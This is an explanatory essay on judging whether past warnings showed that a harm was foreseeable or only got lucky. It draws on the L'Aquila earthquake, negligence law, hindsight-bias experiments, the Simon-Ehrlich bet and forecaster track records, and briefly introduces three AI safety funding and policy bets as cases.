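# What distinguishes a warning that shows foreseeability from dissent that got lucky

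## What a warning can and cannot show about foreseeability

A warning is a dated statement, made before the outcome, that a decision will or may lead to a described harm. Courts, public inquiries, historians and journalists look for warnings after a decision has gone badly, because a warning seems to show that the people in charge could have known better. An outcome was foreseeable if a careful person with the evidence then available would have thought it likely enough to affect the decision. The usual argument is that a critic predicted the harm and the harm came, so it was foreseeable and those who dismissed the critic were at fault.

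The earthquake that killed 309 people around L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009 prompted this argument within a day. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, had been predicting a large earthquake from his measurements of radon, a gas that seeps from the ground. Officials had publicly contradicted him. *Unforeseeable Disaster* (2009), by the German broadcaster DW, said that some of the dead might have survived if residents had followed his advice to leave their homes.

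The prediction itself was less impressive than that suggests. The seismologist Warner Marzocchi said in the Los Angeles Times' *Did scientist foresee the Italy quake?* that Giuliani had told the mayor of Sulmona, about 30 miles from L'Aquila, to expect an earthquake in six to 24 hours. Some residents left, nothing happened, and they had come home by the time the earthquake struck near L'Aquila. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) counted at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March, and found no evidence that Giuliani had given the civil authorities a valid prediction of the main shock.

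### What the inference leaves out

Even with a better prediction, the argument would need further premises, including that somebody did give a warning. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) found that most of the sources cited in the literature on the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the standard example of governments ignoring warnings, contained no actual warning. They distinguish warnings from mere indications and attribute the confusion partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning of it.

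Large decisions nearly always have opponents, so finding one in the archives is weak evidence that a disaster was foreseeable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a historian starts at even odds on whether a disaster was foreseeable, and that searches find an objector in 90 per cent of foreseeable disasters and 80 per cent of unforeseeable ones. By Bayes' rule, finding an objector multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to 53. An objector who gave a reasoned account of how the harm would arise can be much stronger evidence. If searches find such objectors in 60 per cent of foreseeable disasters and 10 per cent of unforeseeable ones, finding one multiplies the original odds by six, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to 86.

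Finally, showing that a harm was foreseeable does not show that the decision maker was at fault. A decision maker can foresee a harm, estimate its probability sensibly and still be right to go ahead if the burden of the precautions would outweigh their benefit.

### Three questions

A warner was right if what happened matched the warning. Whether the warner was justified is a separate question, which depends on the evidence and reasoning they had at the time. Whether the decision maker should have acted is a third question, which depends on what the decision maker knew or should have found out, and on the downsides of acting.

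In an invented case, a town council plans a summer fair on a riverside meadow. A resident writes that the meadow will flood that weekend, because it last flooded seven years ago and the river floods every seven years. The river has no such cycle. But according to the council's own records, the chance of a flood that week is one in ten. A flood would do £100,000 of damage, and moving the fair uphill would cost £2,000. The council throws the letter away, heavy rain falls upstream, and the meadow floods.

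The resident was right but had no justification for the warning. The council should still have moved the fair, because the expected loss based on its own records was £10,000 and moving would have cost £2,000. The letter added nothing to that calculation. If the records had shown a one in a hundred chance of a flood, the expected loss would have been £1,000, and the council would have been wise to stay on the meadow, even with the same letter and the same flood.

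American negligence law uses the same arithmetic under the name of the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in 1947. A person is careless who omits a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an authoritative summary of this body of law, replaces P and L in the formula with the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of the harm. The test is how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand, even if nobody actually foresaw it. Reasonable care may also require a person to find out how likely an injury is, so a council that never checked its flood records could not use its ignorance of them as a defence.

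At L'Aquila the three answers differ in much the same way. Giuliani was right only in the loose sense that a destructive earthquake struck the region. The specialists in Scientific American's *Did a Technician Accurately Forecast the L'Aquila Earthquake* did not think he was justified. John Rundle, who forecasts earthquakes at the University of California, pointed out that rainfall and changes in air pressure also release radon, which causes too many false alarms. He and the geophysicist Shawn Larsen thought Giuliani had at most made a lucky guess.

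Whether the authorities should have acted is a harder question. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, writes in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that months of small tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake, perhaps a hundredfold from its long-term average. Even after such increases, the chance typically stays below 1 per cent a day. He estimates that a false alarm was more than a hundred times as likely as a missed earthquake, which is a strong reason not to evacuate a city.

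The officials could still have taken smaller steps, such as telling people that the hazard had risen and advising them how to prepare. Instead, a senior civil protection official told the press that there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy, which was scientifically wrong. On the night of the earthquake, a resident named Vincenzo Vittorini, who remembered assurances of this kind, persuaded his family to stay indoors, although local custom was to wait outside. Their building collapsed and killed his wife and daughter. This is evidence that the authorities handled the crisis badly, and it does not depend on Giuliani's radon predictions. Jordan thinks those predictions made matters worse, because they drew officials into answering yes or no to a question that had only a probabilistic answer. He does not go so far as to call the officials' conduct criminal.

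### Good reasons, bad reasons and outcomes

Setting the quality of a warner's reasons against the outcome gives four combinations.

| | The harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasons** | Evidence of foreseeability, provided the harm came about in the way the warner described | A sound warning that did not come true |
| **Bad reasons** | Lucky dissent | A false alarm |

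Lucky dissent is an objection whose predicted outcome occurred for reasons largely unrelated to the ones given. The letter about the seven-year cycle is an example. A well-founded prediction can also come true by luck, as it would have if the resident had cited the flood records and a burst water main had then flooded the meadow. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, note that intelligence analysts can reach correct conclusions for the wrong reasons, because an overestimate and an underestimate cancel out or because a chance event intervenes. They adopt the political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between mistakes that follow from a sound process and mistakes that better collection and analysis would have avoided.

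People seldom study sound warnings that did not come true, because inquiries follow disasters. Yet such warnings should be common. A careful person will often warn of a harm that has a one-in-five chance of happening but is bad enough to guard against. Of ten such warnings, all perfectly judged, eight on average will not come true, and if the ten risks are independent, there is roughly an 11 per cent chance that none will. Anyone who judges the ten people by results will call most of them alarmists and one or two of them prophets, although all ten reasoned equally well. This is a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision maker's information was the same. A warning may also not come true because people heeded it and took precautions that prevented the harm.

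Parkfield, a small town in California, is a real but imperfect example. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey noticed that earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there at roughly regular intervals, and after studying the fault it predicted another between 1988 and 1993. Scientific American reported that the earthquake came in 2004. The Survey's reasons may not have been good, since a handful of past earthquakes is weak evidence for a regular interval, but it made an argument that other seismologists could check. Judged on results alone, it still did worse than the radon technician, because it missed its window by eleven years and an earthquake struck his region within weeks.

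### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody warned of it. The long-term danger at L'Aquila was plain without Giuliani's warnings. Italy's 2004 seismic hazard model placed the town in one of the country's most dangerous zones, and from that standpoint, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection wrote, the earthquake "was no surprise". In organisations, people may stay silent because some senior decision makers, as Ikani and colleagues observe, intimidate or exclude those who bring them inconvenient advice. Where that happens, a lack of recorded objections is little evidence of what a careful person could have seen, and it would be perverse to count it in the decision maker's favour.

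A warning that comes true may have been a guess, and a guess doesn't show what the evidence supported. Even a well-founded warning may not make the harm foreseeable to its recipient, who has to weigh the source as well as the message. The source may have a poor record, have raised false alarms before, or contradict others with more authority. For this reason, Western governments hesitated to take Georgia's account of Russian intentions at face value before the 2008 war. Ikani and colleagues consider such disbelief understandable, but they would hold decision makers accountable for dismissing high-quality analysis out of laziness, denial or wishful thinking.

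When a warning sets out reasoning from facts available at the time to the harm that followed, it is difficult to maintain that no one could have made the connection. A warning can also change the recipient's position, whatever the writer's motives. A council that has received a letter pointing to page 12 of its own flood records has less excuse than one that has not. A bare prediction of disaster has neither effect, because both depend on what the warning contains.

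### Four criteria

Four criteria help to separate a warning that shows foreseeability from one that got lucky.

- **Mechanistic specificity** is the degree to which a warning names the causal steps from the decision to the harm, judged from its text alone.
- **Conditional prediction** means that the warner said what would happen if a stated condition held, such as the decision going ahead, so that one can ask whether the harm would have come anyway.
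- **Match of routes** compares the stated route, the causal chain by which the warner said the harm would come about, with the actual route, the chain by which it did come about as far as the record shows.
- **Uptake** is what informed contemporaries did with the warning: whether they accepted it, answered it, acted on it or ignored it.

### Three bets in AI safety

People also dispute who foresaw what about several strategic bets in AI safety. A strategic bet is a decision by people or organisations concerned with AI risk to commit money, talent or reputation to one approach under uncertainty. Three of these bets drew early objections, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose focus areas include AI risk, funded two of the three.

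OpenAI, an AI research company, began in December 2015 as a non-profit with a planned $1 billion from Elon Musk, Amazon and others (Higginbotham, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, 2015). In 2017 Open Philanthropy added $30 million over three years in a partnership that gave Open Philanthropy's executive director a seat on OpenAI's board. The founders hoped to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make a profit, and to spread it as widely "as is possible safely", in the words of the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015).

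In September 2023, Anthropic, another AI developer, published a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties further development or deployment of its models to safeguards matched to their capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company promised to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and hoped that all developers of the most advanced systems would adopt such policies.

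The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, focused in the 2010s on mathematical questions about how a highly capable AI would reason and choose. MIRI hoped the answers would let later engineers build advanced AI that reliably did what its designers intended. Open Philanthropy (2017) granted it $3.75 million over three years, after granting it $500,000 in 2016.

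## How knowing the outcome distorts the reading of old warnings

People who now read the early objections to OpenAI or to responsible scaling policies know some of what happened next, unlike the people who first received them. This knowledge can produce hindsight bias. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1970s and find that people mostly do not notice it in their own judgement.

### Fischhoff's experiments

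Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some facts in it favoured the Gurkhas, who were brave and knew how to fight in mountains, and others favoured the British, whose officers eventually learned caution. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. The sentence was false for three of these groups, since the British won.

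In one version of the experiment, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

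Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The odds rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Every version contained the same sentence about officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who did not know the ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on average, compared with 5.78 for those who read that the British had won and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. A line in an old memo can likewise seem more important once readers know what happened.

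These results alone do not show a mistake, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff's next two experiments are harder to explain that way. He gave 80 other students the stories with their endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not known the ending. He then asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the endings, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who did not. Someone judging what a company's board should have expected faces a similar task.

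FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, may not be independent of the Seda study, since both also looked at depressive symptoms and reported their main result in almost the same words.

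The evidence for hindsight bias comes from more than one study design, and researchers have also found the bias in medical diagnosis, auditing, labour disputes and sport. Historians should expect it to affect them, but they cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, from every estimate.

### The warner, the historian and the accused

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability, as they use the word, is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen"). People can believe this even about an outcome that no careful person would have thought likely beforehand.

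The main danger for people who gave a warning is that they misremember what they predicted. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A critic who told a colleague that a project might fail can therefore sincerely remember predicting that it would. This makes an interview recorded after the failure much weaker evidence of what the critic predicted than the original message.

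A historian who was not involved has no earlier prediction to misremember, so the greater risk is seeing the outcome as inevitable. Roese and Vohs report that the more coherent an explanation is, the more inevitable the outcome seems. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that many causes will shape the future but explain a known outcome by one or a few. An old warning makes this easy because it gives the historian a cause that already fits the outcome.

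Observers who know the outcome overestimate what an accused decision maker could have foreseen, as the students did in Fischhoff's third experiment. The decision maker may underestimate it. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of something that went wrong tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew all along. A former critic and a former executive can therefore give sincere accounts of the same meeting that differ for reasons unrelated to what anyone said there.

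Roese and Vohs concede that the evidence for separate levels of hindsight bias is sparse, but one study does support the distinction. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants' memories of their own expectations moved 7.2 points towards the outcome after they learned it, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before. Asking a witness whether the failure was foreseeable therefore doesn't test whether the witness remembers the warning correctly.

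### Judging a decision by its result

Unlike hindsight bias, outcome bias can occur even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. In five studies reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, together with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good.

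The first of these studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 that supports the original result. Sanchirico raises a more serious objection in *Finding Error* (2003). He points out that students might reasonably have assumed that a doctor knew things about the patient that the description left out. If so, a death would be some evidence that the doctor had missed something.

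Knowing the outcome affects even specialists' judgments. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked practising anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that described the same care, one ending in a temporary injury and the other in a permanent one, and each reviewer saw only one version. Reviewers were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

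Baron and Hershey thought that hindsight bias explains part of outcome bias, because a bad result seems more probable once it has happened, which makes the decision to risk it seem worse. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested this against the idea that the two biases work separately, and they reported "independent outcome and hindsight effects" in their subtitle. If they are right, a historian who has worked out how likely a disaster looked beforehand may still judge the decision too harshly because of how many people died.

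### A flood judged before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, showed how much knowing the outcome can change a judgment of negligence. They based their experiment on a real lawsuit about a city's new drawbridge, which could trap debris in winter and flood the land upstream. The city could have hired an operator to watch the bridge and raise it when necessary.

One group of participants advised the city before any flood, and were told to recommend hiring an operator if they put the chance of flood damage above 10 per cent. Another group, acting as jurors, read the same background but also learned that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery. They were told to find the city negligent if the chance of flood damage had been above 10 per cent before the flood.

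Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007) reports that 76 per cent of those who judged in foresight thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, while the other 24 per cent favoured it. Of those who judged in hindsight, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not having taken it. A third group received the same information as the hindsight group and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent.

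Knowing about the flood may not explain the whole 33-point gap. The participants who judged without that knowledge imagined themselves helping an urban planning committee, while the jurors had an injured party to consider. People may apply a 10 per cent threshold differently in those two roles. Historians and journalists writing about a disaster are usually in a position more like the jurors'.

### What reduces the bias

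Telling people to ignore the outcome made very little difference in these experiments. In Fischhoff's, it reduced the average effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the drawbridge experiment, it reduced findings of negligence by one percentage point. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias "has no discernible effect".

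At least one result suggests that some people may be able to set a known outcome aside when the difference between a hindsight question and a foresight question is plain to them. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85 per cent under hindsight instructions, and then 49.22 per cent under foresight instructions. The drop was as large as the usual hindsight bias. It would be unwise to count on this ability outside the laboratory, where few people answer both questions.

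Considering alternatives works better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave physicians a patient's symptoms, several candidate diagnoses and the diagnosis that had proved correct. They asked some physicians to give a reason why each candidate might have been true. Roese and Vohs report that this reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. They recommend thinking of no more than two or three alternatives. People who struggle to list many tend to take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, which makes the bias worse.

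Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. A meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) linked expertise to a smaller bias, but a larger one by Guilbault and colleagues (2004), which used a stricter definition of an expert, found no relationship. A specialist in AI policy who reads old AI policy documents should therefore take the same precautions as anyone else. Before deciding that a warning was prescient, the reader can write down two or three ways events might have gone differently and note which sentences in the file would then have seemed important.

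### Warnings in the archive

Most of these experiments measured probabilities, so applying them to documents takes some inference. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) describes a case that makes the inference easier. In 1974 Carl Cletus Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner in Oregon, absconded on an overnight pass. He later kidnapped a couple and probably murdered them. A local newspaper blamed the prison's screening and wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. The warden had read the same record. If Bowles had come back the next morning, his good behaviour would have seemed a sound reason for the pass.

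Relying on memory instead of the text distorts the reading further. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which participants read about a date that, in one version, ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it. People can misremember warnings in the same way. Suppose an engineer writes, "I'm a little uneasy about this supplier, though it will probably be fine." The supplier goes bankrupt. Colleagues remember that the engineer was uneasy about the supplier, then that the engineer warned them about it, and eventually a journalist reports that the engineer predicted the bankruptcy. By then, a vague unease has become a specific prediction and the hedge has been lost. Using the warning as evidence therefore requires the original sentence, with its date and its hedge.

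A faithful quotation can still mislead if the researcher found it by searching for the disaster. Yudkowsky writes that shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he expected someone to turn up minor intelligence warnings about them. He thought the agencies had probably received minor warnings about al-Qaeda, but also about mafia activity, nuclear material for sale and an invasion from Mars. A search of the files for al-Qaeda finds only the first kind. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, made the same point about military intelligence in a passage that Fischhoff quotes. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings before it.

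Yudkowsky argues that this leads people to underestimate what prevention would have cost. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had lost its flexibility in the cold. To prevent this without hindsight, he says, NASA would have had to deal with every warning sign that looked as serious as the one about the seals. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 such signs and that each would have cost $1 million to resolve. The managers would then have faced a bill of $50 million, but a critic who knows the outcome sees only the $1 million for the seals. The managers might still have been wrong not to pay, but to show this the critic would have to argue that preventing the disaster was worth $50 million.

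The strength of this defence depends on how many other warnings actually looked as serious, and Yudkowsky doesn't count them for either case. One reader of his post objected that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism seemed to have worried about something very like the attacks, and that their superiors had ignored them. The reader was asked in reply which other 50 things those officials had been worried about. A researcher can often find this out from an archive by taking all the warnings an organisation received in a given year, rather than only those that mention the eventual harm, and checking whether the famous one stood out.

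### When an outcome is evidence

Some updating on an outcome is rational. Someone who sees a die land on six ten times in a row should conclude that it is probably loaded, and may fairly suspect that its owner knew. Fischhoff accepted that an outcome could teach a reader something about similar cases. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that hindsight bias appeared together with better estimates of new objects of the same kind. The participants seem to have misremembered their old guesses partly because they had learned something.

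Sanchirico applies this to legal judgements about what a defendant knew, separating two steps. First, an accident is evidence that the risk was high. Second, if the defendant was in a position to know the risk, a high risk is evidence that they knew it was high. The second step matters only when the defendant cannot or will not say everything they knew, because otherwise their knowledge would not need to be inferred.

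He calculates the size of the effect using two urns, one with 75 red balls and 25 black, the other with 25 red and 75 black. A coin toss decides which urn is used. An insider draws a ball, looks at it privately and puts it back. An outsider then sees a second ball drawn from the same urn, which is red, and has to judge whether the insider's ball was red too. The insider represents the decision maker, a red ball in the private draw represents a sign of danger, and the second draw represents the accident.

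Before the public draw, the outsider should think it 50 per cent likely that the insider saw red. A red ball is three times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so the public draw raises the probability of that urn from 50 per cent to 75. The probability that the insider saw red is then

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The accident raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that the insider had a sign of danger from 50 to 62.5 per cent. This change is half as large as the change in the outsider's view of the urn. The same factor of three applies to a historian who starts at even odds on whether the chance of a flood was 5 or 15 per cent. After one flood, the historian should think the higher figure 75 per cent likely, and should be less confident than that about what the council knew.

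Part of the gap in the drawbridge experiment may therefore be rational. Sanchirico notes that the city had been operating the bridge for several months, so jurors could reasonably suppose that it knew more about the debris than their summary included. He adds that if people adjust too little for this, hindsight bias might even bring them closer to the right answer. He proposes an experiment to separate the two effects but does not report one, so nobody can yet say that they cancel out. Courts have not settled how to treat outcomes as evidence, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, calls their treatment "scattershot".

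The rational explanation fits Fischhoff's third experiment much less well. The students there were judging other students who had read the same short passage and had no inside knowledge, yet they still overestimated how strongly those students would have expected the outcome. A historian with a complete file is in a similar position. If the minutes show everything that a board knew, the later disaster adds little evidence about the board's knowledge, though it can still be evidence of how large the risk was. The disaster has no bearing on what a surviving letter of warning said, because the historian can read the letter.

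## How a true prediction can be luck, and what track records reveal

A historian who has the original letter still has to decide whether its writer was right by luck. Philosophers have studied a similar problem since 1963, when Edmund Gettier argued that a person can believe something true, for good reasons, and still not know it.

### Luck in a true belief

In one of Gettier's examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion was true and he had good reasons for it, but it was true because of his own coins, about which he had no evidence.

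Smith's belief lacks what the philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls safety. A belief is safe if it is true in nearly all the possible situations that closely resemble the actual one and in which the person forms it by the same method. Smith's belief is unsafe because he would have reached the same conclusion if he had had nine coins in his pocket, and he would have been wrong.

The resident who thought the river flooded every seven years fails it more badly. That resident would have sent the same letter seven years after any flood, and the meadow would usually have stayed dry. If a resident cites sound flood records but a burst water main then floods the meadow, that resident is in Smith's position.

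For predictions, the test needs a small change. If the chance of a flood is one in ten, a resident who reports that chance correctly will see no flood nine times out of ten, so the test shouldn't require a flood in nearly all similar situations. Instead, the resident's method should give roughly correct probabilities when applied to other weeks and other rivers.

The answer also depends on how we describe the method. We could describe what the second resident did as "checking the flood records", which is reliable, or as "writing to the council about the meadow", which is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have no agreed solution. For a written warning, it is sensible to treat the warner's stated reasoning as the method and ask how well it would have worked in other cases.

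### A bet on metal prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had argued that population was growing faster than the supply of food and resources. Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding substitutes, new deposits and more efficient uses. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

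The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet the real price of all five metals fell. Ehrlich's side lost $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*, because the metals had lost more than half their value. Many people took this as proof that Simon was right about scarcity.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won if Ehrlich and Simon had made the same bet in other years. They used inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals from 1900 to 2008. For every possible starting year, they simulated buying equal dollar amounts of each metal and tracked the total value over 10 and 25 years.

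| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 99 | 84 |
| Won by Ehrlich | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Won by Simon | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Average return for Ehrlich | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade on which they actually bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. His best would have been 1998 to 2008.

Given these figures, Simon's victory is weak evidence for his theory. Someone who bet on falling prices every year would have lost more often than not. By Pritchard's test, a ten-year bet that rests only on general faith in technology is not safe.

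The same figures are also weak evidence for Ehrlich. Neighbouring ten-year periods share nine of their years, so the 99 bets are far from independent. The data contain only ten full decades that do not overlap, and a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38 per cent of the time. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of the ten decades of the twentieth century, in which McClintick and Emmett (2005) found that Simon would have won five of the decades by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

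The average return also depends heavily on a single period. The working-paper version of *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009) used data that ended one year earlier, and Ehrlich's average ten-year return was 10.5 per cent. Adding the period from 1998 to 2008 raised it to 12.8 per cent. If nothing else in the data changed, that one period must have returned roughly 240 per cent.

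Re-running the bet also treats 1980 as if it were any other year. If Simon had good reason to think that metals were unusually expensive in 1980, what happened after 1910 or 1950 is poor evidence about his judgement. *Better lucky than good*, an article in financial economics, treats the wager as a short sale, in which Simon sold metals that Ehrlich had picked, and examines the choice of metals, amounts and period. This approach is more promising because it is closer to asking what a careful investor would have expected in 1980.

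Metal prices may also have been unable to settle the argument. Kiel and colleagues point out that prices depend on recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval as well as on scarcity. If a recession had caused the fall, Simon would have been right for a reason he did not give. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, goes further and calls both men unskilled and Simon lucky. He argues that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, so they do not measure whether resources as a whole are running out. Simon seems to have claimed less for the bet than his admirers did. According to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, he always admitted he could lose it.

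### Why bold predictions that come true can be a bad sign

Another way to test a successful prediction is to look at the forecaster's other predictions. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that these are often inaccurate, and that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement.

Their explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so careful forecasters assume that striking evidence is partly noise and moderate their predictions. Forecasters who overreact take the evidence at face value and make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one occurs.

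An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Publishers predict the sales of new books, which follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Before publication, test readers give each book a score equal to its eventual sales plus a random error that varies as much as sales do. On average, half of any unusual score is error, so a careful publisher predicts half the score, while a rash one predicts the full score. Over all books, the rash publisher's average squared error is twice the careful publisher's.

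Now take a book that becomes a hit, with sales two standard deviations above average. Say that a publisher "called" the hit by predicting at least 1.5. The careful publisher does so only if the test score is 3 or more, which happens for 16 per cent of such books. The rash publisher needs a score of only 1.5, which happens for 69 per cent of them. If the two kinds of publisher are equally common, the probability that someone who called the hit is rash is

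0.69 / (0.69 + 0.16) = 0.81

Anyone who hires the person who predicted the hit will therefore usually hire the worse forecaster. But ignoring all bold predictions would be a mistake. When the careful publisher predicts sales of 1.5, sales average 1.5, whereas they average 0.75 when the rash publisher makes the same prediction. An outsider could judge how seriously to take the prediction only from the reasoning behind it or a long track record.

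Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and the results were consistent with their model. The participants who made wild predictions that came true were, on average, the worst predictors. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell attributed this to personality, including a tolerance for risk and for being a nonconformist.

According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, Denrell and Fang then studied professional forecasters. They used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 in a regular Wall Street Journal survey, which asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst who correctly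 predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, was the least accurate of all. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others.

One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey for 2005 after predicting higher inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to fall. He had visited a Californian company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough, and decided that people must have money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that firms that reward such successes may end up rewarding "a procession of cranks".

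### How far the finding goes

Three years is a short period, and an unusual stretch of the economy could have favoured one kind of forecaster. A reviewer on the investors' blog Daily Speculations raised this objection and reported that the correlation between successful extreme forecasts and average error was 0.53. The reviewer also objected that the measure makes this correlation inevitable, because people who often predict far from the average are bound to have large errors.

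This second objection is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation, so it hardly refutes them, but it does limit what the correlation can prove. Bold forecasters could have had excellent reasons for some of their successful predictions and still have had bad records overall. A correlation of 0.53 also leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the analyst with six successes was so far from the others that he may account for part of the correlation.

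Extreme forecasts can result from incentives as well as bad judgement. Mitchell and Pearce (2004) studied the same panel of economists in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, and they cite research suggesting that professionals may have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. Denrell says he and Fang chose the survey because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic, but an economist who wants attention can also get it by predicting a slump.

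Denrell and Fang scored numbers, not the arguments behind them, and this is the most important limit on using their results to judge warnings. Rudolf Hauser, a commenter on Daily Speculations, gives the example of someone who predicted the 2008 financial collapse for valid reasons but got the timing wrong. In a survey of quarterly figures, that person would be wrong repeatedly. Hauser thinks such a forecaster might still be worth listening to, although being right once, even for the right reasons, doesn't guarantee being right again.

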